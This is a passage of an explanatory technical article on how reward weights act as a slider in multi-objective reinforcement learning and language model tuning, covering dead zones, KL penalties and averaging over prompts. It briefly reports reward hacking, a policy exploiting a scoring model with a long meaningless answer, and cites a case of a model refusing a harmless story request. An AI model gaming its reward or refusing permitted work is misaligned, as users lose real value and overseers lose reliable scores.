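An action taken only once can also matter because of where it leads. In Deep Sea Treasure with discounting, the selected policy switches from the far treasure to the near one when the weight on time is just under 0.7. From the cell to the right of the start, however, heading for the far treasure remains best until the weight reaches about 0.74. The policies on either side of the jump can therefore differ only in the starting cell, where moving down ends the trip immediately at the near treasure and moving right begins the long trip to the far one.

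A small change in the weight can abruptly change a language model's response if it changes the opening words. The same policy can continue a one-sentence summary or a long list of steps, so a different opening can lead to a different kind of answer.

Neighboring policies differ in one state, so an agent can reach the points between them by randomizing only there. The right proportions depend on how often each policy visits that state, and Luo and Pappas derive them for long-run averages. Suppose one policy spends 40 percent of its time there and its neighbor spends 10 percent. To reach the midpoint between their results, the agent has to take the first policy's action on 80 percent of its visits to the state. If it flips a fair coin instead, it gets only a fifth of the way from the second policy's result to the first's. This happens because the second policy's action keeps the agent away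 for longer, so each choice of that action affects more of the total time.

### Smooth fronts

Some fronts have no corners or straight segments, but a sweep across a smooth front can look much the same. Let x be the score on the first objective and let g(x) be the best score on the second objective that is compatible with it. Assume that g is smooth and that its graph bends downward everywhere, so that its second derivative g″ is negative. The policy maximizes

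w·x + (1 − w)·g(x)

At a maximum between the two ends of the front, the derivative with respect to x is zero:

w + (1 − w)·g′(x) = 0, so g′(x) = −w/(1 − w)

The weight therefore selects a slope, and the policy returns the point where the front has that slope. To find how fast this point moves, differentiate both sides with respect to w. The left side becomes g″(x)·dx/dw and the right side becomes −1/(1 − w)², so

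dx/dw = −1 / ((1 − w)²·g″(x))

Since g″ is negative, x increases with w. Where the front curves sharply, g″ is large in magnitude, so the point barely moves as w changes and the stretch acts like a dead zone. A nearly straight stretch acts like a jump, because g″ is close to zero there and a small change in w moves the point a long way.

The four-answer example is the limiting case. If a tiny arc rounded off the corner at B, the slope along it would have to change from −1/4 on segment AB to −5/3 on segment BC. All the weights from 0.2 to 0.625 would select points on the arc, however small it was. The segments on either side would remain straight, so the policy would still cross each of them at a single weight.

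For a front that is smooth everywhere but almost straight, take

g(x) = 1 − x + 0.1·x·(1 − x)

with x between 0 and 1. This is the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) with a slight bulge, which is only 0.025 high in the middle. The slope goes from −0.9 at one end to −1.1 at the other. Solving g′(x) = −w/(1 − w) at the two ends gives w = 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474, and w = 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. The whole front is crossed between those two weights, which is 5 percent of the slider:

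| w | x | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.53 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

This matches the formula. Here g″ is −0.2 everywhere, so dx/dw is 20 at w = 0.5, and a step of 0.01 in w moves x by about a fifth of its range. On a slider with steps of 0.1, a user would see (0, 1) at the first five settings, the midpoint at 0.5 and (1, 0) at the last five.

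The weights outside the narrow range correspond to slopes that the front doesn't have, so each of them selects one of the endpoints. This front therefore has two very wide dead zones, even though every point on it is the unique optimum at some weight.

The range of weights over which the policy crosses the front depends on how much the slope changes from one end of the front to the other. With a bulge ten times smaller, the policy would cross the whole front between weights of about 0.4975 and 0.5025. With no bulge, the front is a flat segment and all its points tie at 0.5. A user with a coarse slider can't tell these cases apart. A finer slider would let the user find the compromises on the slightly curved fronts, but not on the flat one, no matter how fine it is.

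Engineers ran into this problem long before anyone used weights to steer language models. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains why evenly spaced weights often produce unevenly spaced points, even on fronts without dents. The weight corresponds to the slope of the front, so evenly spaced points may need very uneven weights. The paper works this out for several assumed shapes. On the front above, five points with evenly spaced values of x need weights of about 0.474, 0.487, 0.5, 0.512 and 0.524. The standard weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give only three different points, two of them at the ends.

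Jiang and colleagues measure speed along the front, which avoids favoring the horizontal axis. For two objectives, this speed equals the front's radius of curvature divided by w² + (1 − w)². The divisor only varies between 1/2 and 1, so most of the unevenness on real fronts comes from the curvature. On a quarter circle of radius 1, the speed rises from 1 at the ends to 2 in the middle, so this shape is close to ideal for a slider. On the nearly straight front, the speed in the middle is about 28.

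With three or more objectives, the front is a surface and the weights no longer lie on a line. *SURFACE* (2026) replaces speed with the area of the front that a small region of weights covers. To spread results evenly over the surface, the weights have to be closer together where that area is large.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how unevenly the results were spaced when the weights were evenly spaced, by dividing the longest gap between neighboring results by the shortest. This ratio was only 1.75 on Fishwood, in which an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, but it was 17.16 on their version of Deep Sea Treasure. The ratio would be infinite if two neighboring weights had given the same result, so the front in their version can't have been the one with only two corners. On the task with the underpowered car, the ratio averaged about 75, but it varied so much between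 runs that the exact figure means little.

A language model with half a billion parameters was also trained to summarize Reddit posts, using one score for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the facts. The longest gap was on average 5.89 times the shortest, which is far less uneven than in the four-answer example. Each estimate came from only 64 prompts, so one unusually short gap could inflate this ratio. The training also included a fixed penalty for moving away from a reference model.

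## How a penalty for leaving the reference model softens the switch

When developers tune a language model, they usually subtract from the weighted sum a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, typically the one that training started from. With this penalty, the chatbot's chance of returning C rather than B rises gradually instead of jumping at a single weight. Kim and colleagues note that classic work on multi-objective reinforcement learning generally omits such penalties, although they are central to tuning language models.

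### Why developers add the penalty

Scoring models make mistakes, and a policy trained only for high scores may exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose the scoring model gives a long, meaningless answer a score of (12, 3), which is three points more thorough than C. With the slider at 1 and no penalty, the chatbot would return this answer every time. A reference model that learned from human writing might give it a probability a billion times lower than C's, so the penalty would discourage the policy from returning it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, give two more reasons for the penalty. Without it, the policy can drift away from natural language and forget abilities it had before.

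The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which for one prompt is

KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/ref(y))

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of response y, ref(y) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all responses. The divergence is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. If the reference returns B and C equally often and the policy always returns B, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty for that policy is 0.07 points when β is 0.1 and 0.69 points when β is 1.

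### The best policy under the penalty

Write s(y) for the weighted sum w·r1 + (1 − w)·r2 of response y. The policy now maximizes its average s(y) minus the penalty. The solution is

π*(y) = ref(y)·exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for s(y), which gives

s(y) = β·log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β·log Z

Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

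β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. Any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π*. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses this identity to measure how much a policy loses by optimizing the wrong reward.

The formula amounts to adding β·log ref(y) to each response's weighted sum. This lowers the meaningless answer's total by about 20.7·β points relative to C. At β = 1, the reduction far exceeds the answer's three-point lead, so the chatbot almost never returns it. At β = 0.1, the reduction is only 2.1 points, so the meaningless answer stays ahead.

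*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that π* gives some probability to every response that the reference can produce. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, so does this probability for all but the highest-scoring responses. The chatbot then behaves like the one in the earlier sections. As β grows, the policy approaches the reference and the slider loses its effect.

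### The transition from B to C

Suppose B and C are the only answers and the reference returns them equally often. C's weighted sum exceeds B's by 8·(w − 0.625), so the formula gives

P(C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−8·(w − 0.625)/β))

This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50 percent at the switching weight:

| w | Chance of C at β = 0.1 | Chance of C at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | under 0.01% | 14% |
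| 0.5 | under 0.01% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 12% | 45% |
| 0.625 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 65% |
| 0.8 | almost 100% | 80% |
| 0.9 | almost 100% | 90% |

For any two neighboring corners, the 8 becomes Δ1 + Δ2 and the 0.625 becomes w*. The chance reaches 10 percent when the exponential equals 9 and 90 percent when it equals 1/9. Since log 9 is about 2.197, the distance between those two weights is

4.39·β / (Δ1 + Δ2)

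For B and C, this is about 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.55 at β = 1. With the weaker penalty, a slider with steps of 0.1 still jumps from 12 percent at 0.6 to almost 100 percent at 0.7.

The sum Δ1 + Δ2 is in the denominator, so a given β softens large jumps less than small ones. Between A and B, where the sum is 5 instead of 8, the transition at β = 0.1 is 0.09 wide.

The penalty also makes the flat segment between B and C usable. A user who wants C one time in three has no weight to choose without the penalty, but with it can set the slider to about 0.616 at β = 0.1, or 0.538 at β = 1.

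### When the reference prefers one answer

If the reference returns B more often than C, C needs a higher weighted sum to catch up. The center of the transition moves from w* to

w* + β·log(ref(B)/ref(C)) / (Δ1 + Δ2)

Suppose the reference returns B nine times in ten. The center of the transition moves from 0.625 to about 0.65 at β = 0.1 and to 0.90 at β = 1. The width at each β stays the same, so at β = 1 much of the transition lies beyond the end of the slider. Even with all the weight on thoroughness, the chatbot returns C only 69 percent of the time. If the reference returns B 99 times in 100, that figure drops to 17 percent, and no slider setting makes C the more likely answer.

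At w = 0.625, the weighted sums of B and C are equal, so the chatbot returns them in the same proportions as the reference model, whatever the value of β. A stronger penalty therefore can't make a rare answer more common when its weighted sum ties with that of a common answer.

In a real model, B and C would each stand for a kind of answer that the model can word in many ways. If all wordings of the same kind have the same scores, the formulas still hold, where ref(B) and ref(C) are the total probabilities the reference model gives to each kind. Any single long answer is very improbable, but this doesn't by itself put thorough answers at a disadvantage, because there are many more of them.

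### How fast the behavior changes

A more general rule covers any number of responses. Let d(y) be a response's score on the first objective minus its score on the second, which is −7 for A, −2 for B, 6 for C and 2 for D. Raising w by a small amount changes each weighted sum by d(y) times that amount. Responses with an above-average d gain probability and the others lose it:

d log π*(y)/dw = (d(y) − E[d]) / β

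where E[d] is the policy's average d. Multiplying both sides by π*(y)·d(y) and adding up over all responses gives

dE[r1 − r2]/dw = Var(r1 − r2) / β

The average difference between the two scores therefore changes at a rate equal to its variance divided by β.

This explains both dead zones and jumps. In a dead zone, the policy almost always returns the same answer, so the variance is close to zero and the slider has little to act on. Near a switching weight, the policy returns two very different answers about equally often, so the variance is high. With only B and C, it peaks at 16. At β = 0.1, a step of 0.01 from the center then changes the average difference by about 1.6 of the 8 points that separate the two answers. At w = 0.4, the rate is more than ten million times lower. (The same variance determines how much a chosen response reveals about the weight behind it.)

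The penalty replaces the curve of best achievable sums, which bends sharply at each switching weight, with the smooth curve β·log Z. The slope of this smooth curve is the average difference, and it increases at a rate equal to the variance of the difference divided by β.

Jiang and colleagues derive a closely related formula for the speed at which a policy moves along the front:

speed = √(w² + (1 − w)²) · Var(r1 − r2) / β

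Their objectives include the penalty, so each is an average score minus β·KL. Subtracting one objective from the other cancels the penalty, and the variance rule gives the rate at which this difference changes. At the best policy, a small move along the front doesn't change the weighted sum of the two objectives, so the first must rise at (1 − w) times that rate while the second falls at w times it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the speed along the front is that rate times √(w² + (1 − w)²). The square root varies only between 0.71 and 1, so the speed depends mostly on the variance. Jiang and colleagues use this speed to respace the weights.

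Counting the penalty as part of each objective made little difference in the Reddit summarization experiment. The ratio of the longest gap to the shortest was 5.89 with the penalty included and 6.01 with the rewards alone.

The variance rule applies to the difference between the scores, not to each score alone. Suppose the reference splits evenly between B and a poor answer at (5, 5). At β = 1, moving the slider from 0 to 1 lowers average thoroughness from 5.95 to 5.73. B beats the poor answer by three points on brevity but only one on thoroughness. Shifting weight to thoroughness therefore shrinks B's lead, and the chatbot returns the poor answer more often. Without a penalty, putting more weight on thoroughness can never lower average thoroughness.

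### What the penalty doesn't fix

The odds of getting B or C change gradually, but each response is still one or the other. If the chatbot always returns its most likely answer instead of drawing one at random, the full jump returns.

The penalty doesn't make D the compromise that the slider should offer either. If the reference returns all four answers equally often, the most likely answer is always the one with the highest weighted sum, which is never D. At w = 0.625, D comes up 0.3 percent of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 1 it comes up 22 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent each for B and C. D can become the most likely answer only if the reference returns it more often than B or C. If the reference returns B and C equally often, for example, it has to return D more than exp(0.5/β) times as often as either, because D's weighted sum is always at least 0.5 below the highest. This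 factor is about 1.6 at β = 1 and about 150 at β = 0.1.

A strong penalty smooths the slider but also makes the chatbot less reliable inside the old dead zones. At w = 0.4 and β = 1, with all four answers equally likely under the reference, it returns B 56 percent of the time, A 21 percent, D 14 percent and C 9 percent. The average weighted sum is 6.6, compared with 7.2 for a chatbot that always returns B, so a user who was happy with B now gets less predictable answers that are worse on average.

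However, a weak penalty can lower the value users get if the developer trains the model at one weight and they later want another. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that such a policy concentrates on the best response for its training weight and loses value under weights that favor a different one. For example, a chatbot trained at w = 0.5 with a very weak penalty always returns B. For a user at w = 0.8, B is worth 6.4 and C is worth 7.8, so the user loses 1.4 points. If the developer had trained it on B and C with β = 1, it would return C 27 percent of the time and the average loss would be about 1.0.

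### CAPQL and the proof of continuity

Lu, Herman and Yu designed the algorithm CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning) around this kind of smoothing. At every step, it adds a bonus to each objective's reward, equal to a strength α times the entropy of the policy's choice of action. This entropy is highest when the policy chooses evenly among its actions. Apart from a constant, the bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a reference that picks actions uniformly at random, so α plays the role of β.

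They prove that, with the bonus, the returns change continuously with the weights. They first show that each set of weights has only one best outcome. If two policies with different returns were both best, the two policies would have to choose differently in some state the agent can reach. A third policy that averaged their action probabilities in that state would earn the same average reward there but a larger bonus, because entropy is strictly concave. The first two policies therefore couldn't have been best.

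In the second step, a sequence of weights approaches some target. The corresponding best returns lie in a closed and bounded set, so they have at least one limit point. Any such limit point is best for the target weights, because each return in the sequence was at least as good as every alternative at its own weights. The target has only one best return, so the sequence of returns must converge to it. This rules out jumps, but with a small α the transition can still be too narrow for a user to hit.

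In the two-state process from the previous section, the agent's actions don't affect the next state, so the logistic formula applies to each state separately. In s0, where Δ1 + Δ2 is 8, a strength of α = 0.5 spreads the 10-to-90 percent transition over 0.27 of the slider. Lu, Herman and Yu trained networks on this process to predict the returns at every weight. Without a bonus, the predictions fluctuated around the corners and wrongly showed a continuous path between two of them. At α = 0.1 most of the fluctuations disappeared, and at α = 0.5 the predictions were almost perfect.

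They also compared CAPQL with three other weight-based methods on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The objectives included moving forward, saving effort and staying upright. They trained each method with five random seeds and tested it on ten randomly chosen weights at a time. CAPQL learned faster and reached a higher average weighted return on all four robots.

Two of the rival methods could choose only from a coarse list of actions, which may have hurt their results. The third could choose any action, so it is the fairer comparison, and its results varied much more between seeds than CAPQL's. Some of the improvement may come from exploration rather than smoothness, since an entropy bonus also encourages an agent to explore. The weights all lay within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, so the comparison provides little evidence about the ends of the slider.

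Lu, Herman and Yu tried bonus strengths of 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8 on a one-legged robot called Hopper. Stronger bonuses made training faster and more consistent, but at 0.8 final performance dropped because the policy was optimizing something too different from the original reward. They settled on strengths from 0.005 for a humanoid robot to 0.2 for Hopper, so a developer can't simply reuse a value from another task.

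### Penalty strengths in practice

A value of β means little without the scale of the scores, because only the ratio of the two matters. If the chatbot's scores ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10, Δ1 + Δ2 between B and C would be 0.8. The transition would then be 0.55 wide at β = 0.1, the same width as at β = 1 on the original scale.

Studies of trade-offs between several qualities tend to use moderate penalty values. Jiang and colleagues used 0.05 for their language model, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports fronts at 0.1 and 0.067. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tested values from 0.01 to 0.5 in direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Higher values generally preserved more of the model's general abilities but let it learn less of the new preferences,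 and the default of 0.1 balanced the two well.

Penalties are much weaker, or absent, when developers train models on tasks with answers that a program can check. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value and treats β = 1 as a stress test. Others go lower:

- *AGPO* (2026) compared 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on math problems and got the best results with no penalty, though the differences were small. On one benchmark, first-try accuracy was 77.2, 76.8 and 76.3 percent.
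- *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used no penalty for fixing bugs or number puzzles, but needed 0.001 for writing stories because Llama models didn't train stably without it.
- *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, lowered β from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to 0. In a smaller model, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 on this schedule and to 0.10 without any penalty.

These developers chose β for accuracy or stability, not for steering. On a slider from 0 to 1, β = 0.04 would make the transition from B to C 0.22 wide, which a user could easily find. At β = 0.001 the transition would be only 0.0055 wide, so the policy would in effect jump from B to C as the slider moved.

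GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this loss of variety comes from the objective itself, whatever algorithm optimizes it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces it to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. A trained network's answers may vary even less than the formula predicts. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that can't represent π* exactly may settle on a single good response when β is small, because that is easy to learn. Stopping training early can instead leave more variety than the formula predicts.

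The software may not apply the intended penalty either. Shah and colleagues show that the usual implementation of GRPO, a popular training algorithm, follows a biased gradient. For a single choice between B and C, this is the gradient of the KL divergence with the policy and the reference swapped. If the reference returns B and C equally often, the swapped penalty makes the transition about twice as wide, at 8.89·β/(Δ1 + Δ2).

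Updating the reference during training can sharpen the switch again. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some versions of GRPO do this, using the current policy as the reference. Each update applies the formula again to a policy that already favors the higher-scoring answer. After n full rounds, the result is the same as one round with β/n, so ten rounds at β = 1 make the transition as narrow as one round at β = 0.1.

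## Why an average over many prompts looks smooth when each prompt jumps

Published fronts for language models usually look smooth, partly because of the penalty and partly because each point is an average over many prompts. In *ParetoHqD* (2025), for example, a point is the average reward on the test set for one choice of weights, and *One Model for All* plots its fronts the same way. But a user gets one response to one prompt, and that response can jump while the average hardly moves.

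In the sweep by Karouzos and Aletras, average helpfulness rose by 0.085 points between two neighboring weights. The average would rise by the same amount whether every response became 0.085 points more helpful or 3 percent of the responses became almost 3 points more helpful and the rest stayed the same.

### A hundred prompts with a hundred switching weights

Suppose a policy can choose its response to each prompt independently. Its average weighted sum over the test set is

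w·(average r1) + (1 − w)·(average r2)

The weighted sum of the average scores equals the average of each prompt's weighted sum, so the policy maximizes it by choosing the best response to each prompt separately. All prompts share the same w, but they have different switching weights because their trade-offs differ. A request for a phone number has a high switching weight because a longer answer is less brief and adds little. A question about a medical diagnosis has a low one because a longer answer may add a lot.

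Suppose each of 100 prompts has a short answer that scores (2, 9) and a longer one that gains thoroughness but loses brevity. The gain and the loss always add up to 8 points, as they do between B and C, but the split varies so that the switching weights are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8. The longer answer scores about (8.4, 7.4) on prompts that switch near 0.2 and about (3.6, 2.6) on prompts that switch near 0.8.

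| w | Prompts that get the longer answer | Average thoroughness | Average brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 3.02 | 8.66 |
| 0.4 | 33 | 3.85 | 8.21 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 4.60 | 7.60 |
| 0.6 | 67 | 5.21 | 6.85 |
| 0.7 | 83 | 5.66 | 6.02 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

Between 0.2 and 0.8, the averages move steadily. From 0.5 to 0.6, average thoroughness rises by 0.61 and average brevity falls by 0.75, but no single prompt's scores change by those amounts. On 17 prompts, the policy switches to the longer answer, which is about 3.6 points more thorough and 4.4 less brief. On the other 83, it returns the same answer.

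Each time a prompt switches, the average moves in the direction of that prompt's jump, but only a hundredth as far. The average front has 100 straight segments, one for each switch, ordered from flattest to steepest. Each segment is less than 0.07 points long, so together they look like a smooth curve on a plot. If each prompt had three corners, as in the four-answer example, it would switch twice, and the average front would have 200 segments.

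The speed of the average depends on how many prompts switch near a given weight and how far they jump. The average difference between thoroughness and brevity changes at a rate equal to

(share of prompts switching per unit of w) × (their average Δ1 + Δ2)

In the example, this is 1/0.6 times 8, or about 13.3, so a step of 0.1 changes the difference by about 1.3 points. No prompts switch below 0.2 or above 0.8, so the average has dead zones there too. If the switching weights followed a bell curve instead, the average would move slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle.

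### The Shapley–Folkman theorem

With two possible answers to each of 100 prompts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the whole test set, and each has a pair of average scores. Each prompt has its own set of two points, the score pairs for its two answers. The Minkowski average of these 100 sets contains the average of every combination that takes one point from each set.

The set of average scores over many prompts is nearly convex even if the sets of scores for individual prompts have gaps and dents. This follows from the Shapley–Folkman theorem. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (Kerdreux, Colin and d'Aspremont, 2017) gives a short proof. For two objectives, the theorem implies that a policy can reach any point in the convex hull of the averages by giving a fixed answer to all but at most two prompts, which might need a random mixture of answers. With a hundred prompts, replacing one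 of these mixtures with a single answer from it moves the average by at most a hundredth of the distance between the scores of that prompt's answers.

The proof is by counting. Any point in the hull comes from giving each prompt some mixture of its answers. The shares must satisfy 102 equations. Two fix the average scores, and the other 100 make each prompt's shares add up to one. By Carathéodory's theorem, some solution has at most 102 nonzero shares. Each of the 100 prompts needs at least one, which leaves at most two extra, so at most two prompts have more than one answer in that solution.

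Averaging also removes the dent that contains D. If that prompt appears three times, returning B twice and C once beats returning D all three times, just as randomly mixing B and C does on a single prompt.

Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman worked out the result in private communications, and the economist Ross Starr published it in 1969. Economists have used it to study markets in which buyers have non-convex preferences. For example, a household that buys either one car or none will switch abruptly from one to none at a certain price, but total car sales can still fall gradually as the price rises.

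*Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) points out that classical applications of the theorem usually concern averages, not sums. This matters here because adding prompts leaves each jump the same size in the sum but divides it by a larger number in the average.

The theorem describes which averages a policy can achieve, but not which ones a slider reaches. Suppose all 100 prompts offer a choice between B and C. The policy could return C on any number of them, so there are 101 possible averages, spaced about 0.06 points apart along a straight line. But every prompt switches at a weight of 0.625, so the slider reaches only the two ends of the line, where the prompts all return B or all return C. For the average to change smoothly, the prompts must switch at different weights.

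### When the average jumps too

The average jumps whenever many switching weights are close together. This happens in Fishwood, a task where an agent fishes or collects wood. *One Model for All* uses a version with 200 steps per episode, in which either activity succeeds half the time. The best policies therefore collect 100 items on average, in any mix of fish and wood, and their front is a straight line. Each step is a small choice, much like a prompt in a test set, but all 200 choices have the same switching weight of 0.5. When an agent was trained on weighted sums, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, one objective dominated most of the results.

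The units of the scores can also make switching weights cluster. If the developer in the 100-prompt example scores thoroughness out of 100 instead of 10, the switching weights all fall between 0.02 and 0.29. The slider's first step, from 0 to 0.1, switches 54 prompts. The next two steps switch 32 and 14, and the remaining seven switch none.

The average can also jump if the policy can't choose its response to each prompt independently. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training that makes it more thorough on one prompt may make it more thorough on all of them. In the extreme case, the model could learn only one style and would give either the short answer to all 100 prompts or the longer answer to all of them. The averages would then be (2, 9) or (6, 5), and the model would switch every prompt at w = 0.5. At that weight, either style has an average weighted sum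 of 5.5, while a policy that chose separately for each prompt would get 6.1. Real models adapt to the prompt, so they probably fall between a single style and fully independent choices.

Some evidence on this comes from activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it writes. The user adjusts the vector's strength rather than the weights on objectives, so the geometry of fronts doesn't directly apply. But the strength also works like a slider, and researchers have studied how its effects vary between prompts.

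Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small language models toward 150 concepts, such as using emojis or writing like a caring peer, with the same 50 prompts for each concept. Another model labeled 1.4 million responses as understeered, successful or oversteered, meaning they no longer answered the prompt coherently. Averaged over all concepts and prompts, the understeered share kept falling and the oversteered share kept rising as the steering strength increased. But for some individual concepts, responses went from understeered to oversteered within a small range of strengths. Results varied less between prompts than between concepts. Many prompts therefore seem to switch at about the same strength for those concepts, so averaging over prompts alone wouldn't smooth out the change.

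*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes a simplified language model. At moderate strengths, the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt, which suggests that the strength should be chosen for each prompt. At very high strengths, the model concentrates its probability on the same few words whatever the prompt.

### What a smooth front is evidence of

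A smooth average front is good evidence that the slider controls averages smoothly, which is enough for a company that wants to shorten its chatbot's answers by a tenth across a million conversations. But a user who wants a slightly shorter answer to one question needs the slider to work smoothly on that prompt, and the average front isn't good evidence that it does.

The usual measures of steerability don't show whether individual prompts jump. *One Model for All* reports a rank correlation of 1.00 between the weights and the results in both of its main comparisons. The p-value is 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, which is the probability that eleven items in random order are perfectly sorted, forward or backward. The calculation therefore used eleven averages, one for each weight. If the switching weights in the 100-prompt example ran from 0 to 1, its averages would also have a rank correlation of 1.00, even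 though each prompt changes only once.

The paper also tested weights left out of training and concluded that the model had learned a smooth path across the front. The results support this for the averages, but a model that switched abruptly on each prompt, at different weights spread across the slider, could produce the same averages. *Which Preferences to Train On?* uses hypervolume and the weighted reward averaged over a grid of weights, and neither measure shows how individual prompts change.

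Measures for other kinds of sliders have the same limitation. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) averages the model's response over the test set at each strength, then fits a straight line and uses its slope as the measure of steerability. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested sliders for qualities such as formality on 100 writing prompts, with a language model rating the intensity of each quality on a seven-point scale. Each step of the slider raised the rating by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.32 when the prompt simply stated the desired level as a number. But an average increase of 0.61 could come from small changes in every text or large changes in a few.

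No published study appears to report how the response to each prompt changes as the reward weights move from 0 to 1. The closest evidence is a few examples. *One Model for All* shows responses at three weight settings to a question about how to get close to a crocodile. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggests approaching slowly or distracting the animal with food. With equal weights, it recommends enchantments and leather armor. With all the weight on humor, it recommends a really big hat. Three settings are too few to show where one answer changes to the next.

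*MATO* provides a more striking example, though at only two weights. It reports a "smooth and well-distributed" front for a method that trains a separate model for each weight. Asked for a story about nuclear physics, that method returned an explanation of the strong nuclear force at a helpfulness weight of 0.7 and a hesitant, repetitive refusal at 0.3. A single query can't show how common such changes are, but this one shows that the response to a prompt can change greatly even when the front is smooth.

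Individual responses can even move in the wrong direction. In the steering experiments of *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), between 29 and 43 percent of test samples moved away from the intended behavior. On individual datasets, the share ranged from 3 to 50 percent. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found many datasets in which almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. A policy that maximized the weighted sum exactly for each prompt would never move the wrong way, but a trained network only approximates that policy.

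Developers who run a weight sweep already collect much of the data needed to check individual prompts, because they score each response before averaging. For each step in weight, they could also report the share of prompts whose scores changed by more than a point. In the 100-prompt example, that share would be 17 percent for the step from 0.5 to 0.6. If the model samples its responses, developers would need several per prompt at each weight, because the scores of two responses to the same prompt at the same weight can also differ by more than a point.

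## How training, merging and decoding methods change the sweep

Unlike the chatbot in the four-answer example, real models don't always return the behavior with the highest weighted sum. If a user moves the slider and the model's behavior stays the same, the slider may be in a dead zone, or the model may not be responding to the weight. Moving the slider further usually helps in a dead zone, but a model that doesn't respond to the weight needs retraining or a different method.

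### A test for dead zones

Scoring the old behavior and an alternative under the new weight shows whether the slider is in a dead zone or the model is failing to follow the weight. For example, a model might return B at both 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6, B's weighted sum is 6.8 and C's is 6.6, so B is still the right answer and the slider is in a dead zone. If the model also returns B at 0.8, it is failing to follow the weight, because C's sum there is 7.8 and B's is 6.4.

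Comparing policies across a weight sweep can reveal training runs that missed a better policy. A developer can take the average scores from each setting and recompute their weighted sum at every other setting, without generating new responses. If the policy trained with a weight of 0.3 has a higher weighted sum at 0.8 than the policy trained at 0.8, the 0.8 run missed a better policy.

A rival that scores higher than the model by more than the scoring noise proves that the model missed a better behavior. If no rival does, a dead zone is likely but not certain, because all the runs may have missed the same behavior. A developer can find more rivals by training from other starting points, or by sampling many responses and scoring them.

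If training penalized the policy for moving away from the reference model, the comparison must include that penalty too. At w = 0.4 and β = 1, with all four answers equally likely under the reference, always returning B scores 7.2 without the penalty, while the best policy scores 6.6. With the penalty subtracted, always returning B scores 5.8 and the best policy scores 6.4.

### Training a separate model for each weight

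The most direct method is to run gradient descent once per weight, changing the model's parameters in small steps that improve the weighted sum. In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Degrave and Korshunova (2021) show two versions of a problem with the same objectives and optimizer but different models. Changing the weight moves the result smoothly along the front with one model, but with the other, the results cluster at the two ends whatever the weight.

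The second model's front has a dent (they call it concave). They compare training to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane, where the weight sets the tilt. On a dented front, the balanced point is a saddle. Moving outward to the front improves the weighted sum, but moving along the front in either direction improves it further. The pebble therefore rolls on to one end of the front, and its starting point determines which.

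Here is a front with a dent, where x and g(x) are again the scores on the two objectives and x runs from 0 to 1:

g(x) = 1 − x − 0.5·x·(1 − x)

The weighted sum w·x + (1 − w)·g(x) is lowest at x = 1.5 − w/(1 − w), if that point is on the front. A run that starts to the right of it ends at x = 1, and a run that starts to the left ends at x = 0. If the starting points are spread evenly over x, the weight decides how many runs go each way:

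| w | Lowest point | Runs that end at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | at or beyond x = 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.28 | 72% |
| 0.6 or more | at or below x = 0 | 100% |

An exact optimizer would switch from one extreme to the other at a weight of 0.5. The average over many runs instead changes gradually between weights of 1/3 and 0.6, so it could look like a working slider even though every run ends at an extreme.

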